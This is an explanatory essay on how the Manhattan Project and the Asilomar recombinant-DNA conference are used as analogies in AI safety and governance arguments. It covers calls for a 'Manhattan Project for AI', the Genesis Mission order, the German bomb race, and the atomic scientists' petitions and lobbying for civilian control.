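# The Manhattan Project and the Asilomar conference as precedents in arguments about AI safety

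## The two episodes and how a historical comparison argues

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme, begun in 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. The Asilomar conference was a meeting in California in February 1975 where biologists agreed on the conditions for continuing a new kind of genetic engineering. People who argue about the dangers of AI cite both episodes, and draw opposite conclusions from each. Some cite the Manhattan Project as a reason for a faster national effort on AI, and others as a reason to fear such an effort. People cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but also as evidence that scientists who write their own rules will choose rules that suit them. A precedent is a past episode that someone cites to support a conclusion about what to do now.

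### The bomb, 1939 to 1946

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, which released enough energy, in principle, to power a bomb. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, had already thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, and secretly patented it in 1934. In the summer of 1939 he and the economist Alexander Sachs worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein told Roosevelt that research on chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. The outbreak of war in Europe delayed its delivery. Sachs gave Roosevelt the letter on 11 October, as DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* records, and Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had set up a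 committee to study uranium.

Little happened at first. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, two later findings, in 1940 and 1941, showed that a bomb was feasible and made it a top priority. In 1941 a new body, the S-1 Committee, moved the work from research to development, and in 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The first test came in July 1945. The United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later. Fear of a German bomb had prompted Szilárd to act, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme never came close to producing one. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the American programme from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the materials and secrets under government control.

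### Recombinant DNA, 1972 to 1976

The second episode is the subject of *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The account starts in 1972, when Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University made recombinant DNA, which is DNA that a laboratory makes by joining pieces from different organisms. They combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the result back into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, Herbert Boyer described a far easier method at a research conference, and attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to have the risks examined. The Academy formed a committee chaired by Berg.

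In July 1974 Berg's committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, partly to give time for a conference. Grace found that everyone kept to it. The conference, held at Asilomar the following February, ended the moratorium. It recommended that research continue, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments, and that a small class of experiments be postponed altogether. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. Companies also followed the guidelines, although the NIH could not require them to. The rules loosened as evidence of safety came in, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

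### The parts of the argument

Take the sentence "biologists paused, so AI laboratories can pause". It has a past case, the moratorium of 1974, and a present case, the organisations that build AI models. It has a conclusion, which the speaker carries across from one to the other. It does not mention the features that the two cases share, and the whole inference depends on them. Written out, the argument runs like this:

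1. In 1974 biologists halted a class of their own experiments.
2. AI laboratories now resemble those biologists in the respects that made the halt possible.
3. So AI laboratories can halt a class of their own work.

A listener who nods at the short version has supplied the second line without looking at it.

The word "can" also makes the conclusion a claim about possibility, so the relevant features are those that let people stop: how many laboratories there were, who paid for them, and whether anyone stood to lose money. Grace's list of factors that seemed to matter in the Asilomar case includes the size of the field, the cooperation of funding bodies and commercial involvement. If "can" were replaced with "should", the argument would also require that the dangers be comparable and that the halt of 1974 was a good idea, which does not follow from its having taken place.

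The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong described the general form of a historical analogy in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how American officials reasoned about Vietnam in 1965. Two events agree in one respect, and the reasoner infers that they will agree in another. Khong thought that analogies helped officials decide what kind of situation they were in, how much was at stake and what to do, and helped them judge whether an option would work, whether it was right and what might go wrong. On this view, the comparisons with Korea and Munich helped to produce the decisions. History & Policy (2016) is more sceptical about policymakers in general, arguing that for every case in which they seem to want to learn from history, there is another in which they use it to justify a policy they have already chosen. I doubt that an outsider can usually tell from a speech whether a policymaker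 has learned from history or is using it as a justification.

Richard Neustadt, who studied the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May had a more practical aim in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They thought officials under pressure jumped straight to deciding what to do and took whichever analogy came to mind. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) sets out their remedies. The main one is to sort the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed, then list how any analogy that comes up resembles the situation and differs from it. Another is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May's model case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against a sudden strike. They also considered the Suez crisis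 and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them as less instructive.

The historian Niall Ferguson and the political scientist Graham Allison describe May's one-page version in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*. The user writes the analogy at the top of the page, draws a line down the middle, and labels one column "similar" and the other "different". May advised anyone who could not find three entries for each column to consult a historian. This test is easy to pass, and it doesn't measure how much each entry matters. One difference can invalidate an analogy with ten similarities if the conclusion depends on it.

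### Both comparisons in AI safety writing by 2016

Grace's study of Asilomar is close to an exercise of this kind. MIRI wanted to know whether preparing for advanced AI years ahead was unrealistically ambitious, so it looked for earlier efforts of the same sort. It was studying the nuclear case by April 2014, when Grace questioned a historian of nuclear secrecy about Szilárd in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. The Asilomar study followed in June 2015 and the study of Szilárd in October. MIRI announced the Szilárd study in *New report* (2015). In November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, republished the announcement under its author's name, as Bensinger's *New report* (2015).

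To decide which features to compare, Grace asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, what made AI safety efforts look unpromising. This produced six features: the problem is unlike earlier ones, eminent scientists are not very worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedies are of little use if the danger isn't real, there is one attempt with little feedback, and the work begins fifteen years or more ahead. Asilomar matched fairly well on novelty, complexity and lack of feedback, and partly on the remedies, since better laboratory safety was worth having anyway. It did not match on the other two, because many leading molecular biologists were worried and the hazards lay in experiments already planned. The episode therefore offered only limited reassurance to anyone preparing for a distant danger.

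Hardly any of those six features bears on whether a field can stop work, because Grace was asking a different question. Each conclusion drawn from the same episode needs its own list of relevant features. The comparison also needs to be revisited as AI changes, because the fifteen-year gap described AI as Grace saw it in 2015. Hatz (2025) makes a similar point about comparisons with the bomb in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, arguing that the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it.

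Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, used both comparisons to show that worry about AI was respectable, much like worry about any powerful technology. Eden pointed to the treaties on atomic material and to Asilomar. Eden cited Grace on Asilomar but wrote that the measures there "proved effective", leaving out a qualification made about a year earlier. Grace had found that researchers obeyed the moratorium and laboratory safety improved, but the dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", in the words of MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the Asilomar study, so nobody learned how well the measures would have contained real dangers.

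### What people use a precedent for

Kennedy's advisers used Pearl Harbor as a warning, and much discussion of the atomic bomb in AI safety has the same purpose. For a warning, the two cases need only be similar enough to make the same kind of harm a real possibility. Ord (2022), who studied the making of the bomb for lessons about AI, compares its history to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, and advises against treating it as a map.

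Copying an institution requires much more, because the copy has to work under new conditions. "Manhattan Project" has become a name for any crash programme, a government effort that concentrates money and experts on reaching one technical goal as fast as possible. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* similarly uses "Asilomar" for any process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research and then meet to sort out the issues, and it counts at least two so far. Such a process does not always work in another field. Grace mentions an attempt at one for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the disputes were not scientific.

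A precedent can also support a claim about who should have the authority to decide. Berg believed that the biologists earned a lot of public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own research. Someone who says that AI researchers should do what the biologists did may be asking for similar public trust as well as safety rules, on the ground that the people who build a technology understand it best.

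A historical comparison can also give the speaker a role. An AI researcher can take Szilárd as a model, or speak of an "Oppenheimer moment", the point at which the makers of a technology face moral responsibility for it. The phrase comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Two people could both claim to follow Szilárd and do opposite things, depending on which year they had in mind. In 1939 he was urging a government to hurry, but by 1945 he feared the use of an American bomb and was drafting a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

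One speech may use a precedent in several of these ways at once. Separating them helps because a comparison close enough to support a warning may be much too loose to justify using the precedent as a template.

### Four questions for any use of either episode

The strength of a historical comparison can depend on whether the history is right, as accounts of the Einstein–Szilárd letter show. DocsTeach credits the letter with launching what became the Manhattan Project, and the Nuclear Museum considers it vital. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, describes Roosevelt's approval of uranium research as only the first of many decisions. MIRI goes further, saying that the letter prompted the uranium committee but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The slow start and the findings of 1940 and 1941 fit MIRI's account better than the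 claim that the letter launched the project. Anyone who concludes that a single well-placed letter can set off a crash programme is relying on that claim.

The strength of a historical comparison depends partly on whether the shared features bear on the conclusion. AI and nuclear technology both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a vast scale. These similarities may justify alarm, but they don't help determine whether inspectors could find a hidden AI project. For that question, it matters more that uranium is a physical material and software is not.

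The lesson of a historical comparison depends partly on what the speaker leaves out. The story of the bomb is about foresight if it ends with Roosevelt's reply to Einstein, but if it continues to 1945, it also includes a German rival that was never close to building one and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so a speaker who says that the biologists faced up to the dangers of their work is referring only to the dangers they had agreed to discuss.

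A historical comparison can benefit the people who make it. In 1975 many biologists expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. They got guidelines they had designed themselves, and Grace found that no other federal regulation followed. An AI company that likens itself to them could hope for similar treatment, and an agency or contractor that likens AI to the bomb could hope for money and secrecy. An interested party can still be right about the facts. Szilárd badly wanted an American uranium programme in 1939, and he was correct that a bomb was possible.

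## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Americans rarely called for "a Manhattan Project for" anything during the Cold War. The phrase caught on only after the Soviet Union fell, according to counts from Google's scanned books that the historian Alex Wellerstein published in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). By then people wanted one for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. AI joined the list within a few years, and a presidential order made the comparison in November 2025. The people who make it want quite different things, and several were not asking for more powerful AI.

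### What the callers asked for

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, wrote an op-ed for The Hill in March 2018 that critics have since cited as a call for a crash programme in AI. The institute's *News Articles* page lists the op-ed as "A 'Manhattan Project' for science research". Three weeks earlier, in the *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), he had told a House subcommittee that superintelligence was over-hyped. He was much keener on software that could help a medical researcher find a cure buried in thousands of papers. But he opposed slowing down, because China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

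At a DARPA conference in September 2018, Ron Brachman, who managed AI programmes at the Pentagon research agency until 2005, said it would probably take "some gigantic Manhattan Project" to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old, the Center for Public Integrity reported in *The Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion*. That sounds more like a comment on how hard common sense is than a request for funding. DARPA did announce about $2 billion over five years at the conference, but spread it across some fifty new and existing programmes, according to its *AI Next*. That averages about $8 million a programme each year.

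Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published in November, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a human can. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation did not specify a budget, director or date. All twelve commissioners approved the report. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and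 that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

*A Manhattan Project for AI safety*, published in May 2023, had already proposed a version aimed at safety. At the time, the White House was hosting technology executives and lawmakers were floating proposals, which the article called Washington's "usual playbook". A crash programme for capability succeeds if it makes AI more powerful, but one for safety would have to make AI more controllable faster than other people make it more powerful.

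The Energy Department descends from the Manhattan Project. The bomb project became the Atomic Energy Commission, then in 1974 the Energy Research and Development Administration, and three years later part of the new department, as Poneman (2024) recounts in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. Poneman thought that the analogy between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly" but that the surviving institutions could still be useful for AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright went much further. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said early in 2025, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*. The event brought department scientists together with OpenAI staff at one of the original bomb sites. In March, The Washington Times (2025) reported, Wright said he hated the phrase "AI arms race", since AI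 could speed up drug discovery for every country, though he kept naming the effort after a weapons project. The department posted its own call for a new Manhattan Project on social media that spring, and in July Wright posted that the AI race was "the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* records. These slogans did not include any request to Congress.

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls in its opening section for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump told the Energy Department to build a computing platform on which researchers could train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific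 challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the mission's aim as doubling the productivity of American science.

The order does not mention AGI. It set up a programme for using AI in laboratories, the only government programme to result from the calls for a Manhattan Project. The programme is much closer to Etzioni's 2018 headline, or to the national platform that Stewart and Maykish proposed in *AI-for-Science*, subtitled "A New Kind of Manhattan Project", than to the race that the Commission recommended. The mission was still part of federal science policy in July 2026, when it had its own section in the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026).

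### How the Army built the bomb

Encouraging calculations from Britain helped to end the slow start, and General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project from September 1942. Most of the effort went into factories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, contractors separated uranium-235, the rare kind that can sustain an explosion, from the much more common uranium-238. At Hanford in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium. According to Wellerstein, those two sites took about 80% of the money, and Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapon, took 4%. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and the vast majority did not know what they were making.

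In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion.

In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argued that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission by the summer of 1942, and that what remained was mostly engineering and chemistry on an enormous scale. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, had thought nobody could separate enough uranium without turning the whole country into a factory. On this reading, a government that copied the Manhattan Project would be copying a construction programme with a design laboratory attached. Wright's description of AI as "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" fits this reading quite well. States know how to build power stations and data centres quickly, but it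 is less clear that they know how to speed up the research.

### Science, target and people

The best-known case against the comparison is *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 paper by the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina. They argued that the bomb project succeeded because of an unusual set of circumstances, and that AI had none of them.

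Martin and Halina began with the state of the science. The Manhattan Project drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed very little new physics. Nobody had comparable principles for intelligence, so they thought a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment. That inference now looks weaker, because companies have since spent heavily on larger models and got far more capable ones, still without an agreed theory of why they work. The lack of a theory now matters more for safety. In 1942 physicists worried that a chain reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and they had enough theory to calculate whether it would, but AI developers have no equation for predicting what a new model will do.

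The second difference was how clearly the goal was defined. Building a bomb was hard, but the problem was clear. The project had to get enough of the right material and pack it together fast enough. After the test in July 1945, everyone on the project knew that they had succeeded. Martin and Halina pointed out that people don't even agree on what would count as AGI. This objection has held up better. The Commission's own definition describes systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that merely equalled people would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so Congress could fund the project for years and still argue about whether it had finished. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay prompted by the film *Oppenheimer*, makes the related point that an engineering-first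 approach needs a specific goal. The problem would be worst for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, because a safety programme tries to show that something will not happen, and no single test can show that.

Physicists who fled Central Europe in the 1930s joined a strong young generation of Americans, and the war let the government put nearly all of them to work on one goal, in remote laboratories, under military secrecy. AI researchers worked for competing businesses in 2019 and still do. The official calls would not change that, since the Commission wanted contracts and Trump's order provides for partnership agreements. *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang, 2025) treats this as the decisive difference. In the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas under Genesis it queues for technology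 "like any other customer". The broader point about ownership holds, although Zhang overstates the case by reading the order as telling the energy secretary to secure access to companies' proprietary data. In the order, "secure" is an adjective describing the kind of access the platform should offer.

### Money

The fourth difference was money, the one where the facts have changed most. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. They thought a state could raise that much for one technical project only with single-minded devotion, and probably only in wartime. They found no AI project with funding close to that amount.

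Comparisons between the Manhattan Project's cost and AI companies' spending can easily mislead, because the project's $2 billion was a total over several years, while companies sometimes announce what they spent last year and sometimes what they hope to spend over many years. According to Cold War's *The Beer Can Experiment*, the project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944, or $1.2 billion a year. Allowing for inflation since 2019, the total comes to about $38 billion in 2025 money and the peak rate to about $23 billion a year.

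| | Sum at the time | In 2025 money | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | $2 billion | about $38 billion | money spent over several years |
| Manhattan Project, mid-1944 | $100 million a month | about $23 billion a year | annual rate of spending |
| DARPA's AI campaign, 2018 | $2 billion | about $2.6 billion | five-year commitment |
| Amazon's pledge, 2025 | up to $50 billion | up to $50 billion | commitment |
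| Twenty companies' pledges, July 2025 | $92 billion | $92 billion | commitment |
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2025 | about $91 billion | about $91 billion | one year's spending |

Amazon's pledge, which Zhang's article mentions, is for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for American government customers. If Amazon spends all of it, this infrastructure alone will have cost more than the atomic bomb. Trump announced the $92 billion, for data centres and energy, on the day of Wright's July post. The twenty companies would have to spend it within about four years to match the bomb project's peak rate. Companies may spend less than they pledge, so actual spending is a firmer comparison. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent roughly four times the bomb project's peak annual rate, mostly on servers and data centres, though these also serve search, video and ordinary cloud customers.

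The bomb project looks larger when measured as a share of the economy. In its peak year it took about 0.4% of American national output, which would be around $120 billion today. Alphabet alone spends less than that, but the biggest technology companies together spend much more. On either measure, Martin and Halina were wrong that only a state at war could spend that much. This weakens the argument for a government programme as much as it weakens theirs, because advocates can no longer say that AI needs the state's money. They need another reason, such as security, control over the direction of research, or competition with a rival.

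### The race with Germany

The fifth difference Martin and Halina identified was that the Manhattan Project had a feared rival. Germany had been the center of modern physics, Werner Heisenberg had stayed there, and Allied scientists assumed that the Germans had a head start. Martin and Halina judged in 2019 that no concern about AI reached that scale. The Commission evidently disagreed, since it centered its first recommendation on the word "racing".

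According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. The Americans were beginning their own effort in earnest at about that time, so the Germans were hardly racing them. Groves ordered a counterintelligence operation, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got.

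The usual reply is that the Allies could not have known the state of Germany's bomb program. Martin and Halina accept this, as does Preston (2017), a student thesis on Allied intelligence. Preston found that the Allies had only fragments of information, none of which meant much alone, and that they stayed unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, offers some evidence to the contrary. It describes an informant at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. It says that by the summer of 1942 the British knew the plant was shipping to only two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig, which suggested small experiments, and that they did not tell the Americans. This evidence is weaker than the article suggests. Heavy water plays no part in separating uranium-235, so the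 shipments could not have ruled out a German separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge.

The reply justifies the decision to start, since someone who saw even a modest chance that Hitler would get the bomb first had a strong reason to act in 1939 or 1942. It is a much weaker justification for what came later. By mid-1944, with spending at $100 million a month, Groves and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, recognised that Germany might surrender by the following summer and that Japan would then be the likely first target. The project did not slow down. In what Wellerstein calls mission creep, a weapon that its makers had meant as a deterrent to a German bomb became one that officials assumed they would use, whether or not the enemy had a similar weapon. Ignorance about Germany can't justify that change, because nobody had started the project out of fear of Japan.

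The German case shows that very able people with good reasons can be wrong about a rival for years. It is not evidence that China isn't racing, but it does mean that a claim about China needs its own evidence. The Commission offered little evidence. Its report describes a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency and dominance in several industries, including AI, batteries, aviation and robotics, and mentions AGI only in recommending that the United States build it. China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which Etzioni cited in 2018, is also compatible with an ordinary industrial policy.

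Much of the disagreement comes from using "race" to mean both competition between companies and a state effort to reach AGI first. Chinese and American companies do compete to make better AI, and outsiders can download and test many of the Chinese models, so the US government knows far more about Chinese AI now than it knew about German uranium in 1942. But a good public model does not settle whether the Chinese state has a crash programme to reach AGI first. Better signs would be leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or huge computing sites with no visible customers. The Commission did not address Neustadt and May's question about what new evidence would change its presumption, and its recommendation includes no criterion for when Congress should stop.

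An advocate can answer that the United States should not wait for proof that China is close to AGI. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even a small chance that China is close might justify racing, just as a small chance of a Nazi bomb did in 1939. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that racing does little harm if there turns out to be no rival. The Manhattan Project probably produced nuclear weapons years earlier than peacetime budgets would have, and Soviet spies penetrated it deeply, which helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. A declared American race for AGI could also prompt China to start the programme that the race presupposes. This was not a danger in the 1940s because the Americans kept their programme secret.

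### Who decided

Martin and Halina conceded one strong similarity. The scientists built a working weapon and then had very little say over it. Officials used it on cities despite objections from many of its makers, including the Chicago physicists behind the Franck Report of 1945. Martin and Halina argued that if success in AI includes managing the technology well, the Manhattan Project is a poor example of it.

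Wellerstein's essay, which is about crash programmes in general and doesn't mention AI, explains that secrecy shaped every other part of the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend the budget before a congressional committee, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman, were scolded. Later the administration let a handful of politicians in on the secret, and they approved the spending and kept their colleagues quiet. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb. Wellerstein has since concluded that even Truman, by then president, was not briefed in detail on how the military would use it, as he discussed in an interview with Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics.

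Haste made this worse. The Secretary of War did not appoint a committee to consider the end of the war and its aftermath until May 1945, three months before Hiroshima, and the committee considered the international consequences only vaguely. The United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy. Its officials believed that there was a single atomic "secret" and that their monopoly would last. Stalin, however, had known about the project while it was still secret from the American public.

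Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to the Energy Department's post, uses this history to argue against the AI version. It treats the project as a warning about what happens when a state conscripts science, and calls for a global effort to demilitarise technology instead. Defenders can say that they are borrowing less from the original than this criticism assumes. Trump's order claims a likeness only in "urgency and ambition", and it is public, whereas the documents that launched the bomb project were secret. Wellerstein's objections therefore weaken the case for Genesis only modestly. They apply more strongly to the Commission's proposal, because a government that believed it was racing to acquire a decisive capability would want to keep rivals from stealing it, and would find that hard to do without much of the old secrecy.

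A Manhattan Project for AI would also take over some decisions that AI workers can still influence. In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in military images, and the company said it would leave when its contract ended, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Scientists at Los Alamos had no comparable way to withdraw their laboratory from the war. The more an AI programme resembled the Manhattan Project, the better the one similarity that Martin and Halina identified would apply. They preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piecemeal amid arguments over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

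Wellerstein allows for another Manhattan Project if a threat ever appears on the scale of the feared Nazi bomb. His complaint about the first one conflicts with Zhang's complaint about Genesis. Zhang counts six uses of "subject to available appropriations" in Trump's order and concludes that the mission has no guaranteed money, though the department has since chosen 278 projects for grants. The phrase means that Congress has to approve the funds, whereas Bush went to Roosevelt in 1942 to avoid asking Congress.

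## The atomic scientists' dissent and lobbying as a model for AI researchers

The scientists who built the bomb failed to keep the Army from dropping it on cities, but within a year they had helped defeat the Army's plan for running atomic energy after the war. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, offered them as a model in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay published in The Atlantic in the summer of 2023, when the film *Oppenheimer* came out. The line under the headline read, "AI developers should follow that example." Hansen thought that people who create a revolutionary technology know enough to help society with its dangers and have a moral duty to do so.

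The scientists Hansen discusses worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's Chicago branch, which achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. He took three lessons from them: nobody can withdraw scientific knowledge once it exists, governments can still regulate its effects, and civilians should make the major decisions about its use, openly and democratically. He cites Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), which uses archives and interviews to trace the scientists' movement from 1945 to 1947. Smith had spent the war at Los Alamos, where her husband was a metallurgist, so she had unusual access to her subjects and some reason to sympathise with them.

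AI safety researchers have paid more attention to Szilárd, and to what he did before the war. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced its risk. MIRI published Grace's study of him in 2015 partly to check whether that was true.

### Szilárd and secrecy, 1934 to 1940

According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Szilárd offered his 1934 patent on the chain reaction to the British War Office to keep secret, and the government had accepted it by 1936. The Admiralty finally took it. MIRI could not tell whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

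After chemists split the uranium atom, the prospects for a bomb depended heavily on how many neutrons each splitting atom released, because too few would not sustain a chain reaction. Early in 1939 several laboratories began counting them, and Szilárd asked their physicists not to publish the results. Many sensitive papers were withheld, but in Paris Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back his team's count, and according to MIRI its publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilárd's plan required every laboratory to agree, and he had no way to reward or punish one that refused.

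Szilárd had more success with secrecy in 1940. Enrico Fermi, who was working with him at Columbia University, had found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Szilárd talked Fermi out of publishing the measurement. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and settled on heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is probably the best evidence that Szilárd's secrecy hurt the German project, but it isn't conclusive, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the test.

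MIRI concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the Germans "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes. They may have made little difference to what actually happened, since the German programme fell far behind for other reasons. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance, reports that Grace judged the efforts overall a limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace also gave the early efforts some credit for the censorship that followed and for making physicists think harder about how others might use their research.

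This record broadly fits Hansen's first lesson, that nobody can call knowledge back. But Szilárd wanted only a delay of a few years while Germany was the danger, and he may have slightly succeeded. Some proposals for AI also rely on a delay. Ord used the bomb project to argue against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies got the main ideas out of Los Alamos, so Ord expected that an AI project with equally tight security would still have rivals close behind it and very little time left for safety. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who thought secrecy could itself do harm by damaging deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs.

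### The Franck Report and the petition

By 1943 the main work had moved to Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and the scientists who stayed in Chicago had time to think about what would happen to the bomb. One of them, the German physicist James Franck, had been an officer in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War. His friend Niels Bohr had criticised him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven on the political consequences of atomic energy.

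The Franck Report, which the committee finished on 11 June, argued on practical grounds that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because other countries knew the basic science. After that, only an international agreement could protect American cities, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The committee therefore wanted the United States to show the bomb to observers from many nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. Martin and Halina credit the report with anticipating much of the Cold War, including the arms race and the difficulty of international control.

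Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended, on 1 June, that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. The committee's panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilárd's petition followed in July. An early draft opposed any atomic attack on Japan at that stage of the war. The final version, dated 17 July, asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy scientists at Chicago signed it. Szilárd sent the petition through the project's own channels to avoid breaching security, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, too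 late for Truman to see it before Hiroshima. The Army then classified it, which stopped Szilárd from publishing it. According to Physics Today, General Groves had at one point wanted to imprison Szilárd as a security risk, but Stimson prevented it.

The Chicago scientists also disagreed among themselves. That month the laboratory's director polled 150 of them. The largest group, 46%, favored a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers present, 15% would have left the method to the military, and 13% did not want the bomb used in the war. Most wanted something short of full use, but "military demonstration" was vague enough that an official could take it as support for bombing a city.

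The dissenters could not go to the newspapers, to Congress or even to most of their colleagues at the other sites. They had to send their objections through the officials whose plans they opposed, and those officials had already made up their minds. An AI researcher who writes an internal memo against releasing a model is in a similar position to Franck, except that the researcher can usually resign and talk about it afterwards, whereas Joseph Rotblat could not say why he left Los Alamos in 1944.

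### The campaign for civilian control

The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public, which allowed the scientists to argue openly. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have given control of atomic energy to nine part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to fill those posts, and set heavy penalties for security breaches. May's committee held one day of hearings on the bill.

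Many scientists took this to mean that the Army would control their research permanently. They formed associations at the project's main sites, and that autumn the associations joined in a national federation. They lectured, wrote opinion essays and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as Hansen recounts in The Atlantic. Under pressure, May reopened the hearings for a day, and Szilárd testified. The bill stalled, and Truman stopped supporting it. In December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. The scientists lobbied for it through the first half of 1946, and it became the Atomic Energy Act.

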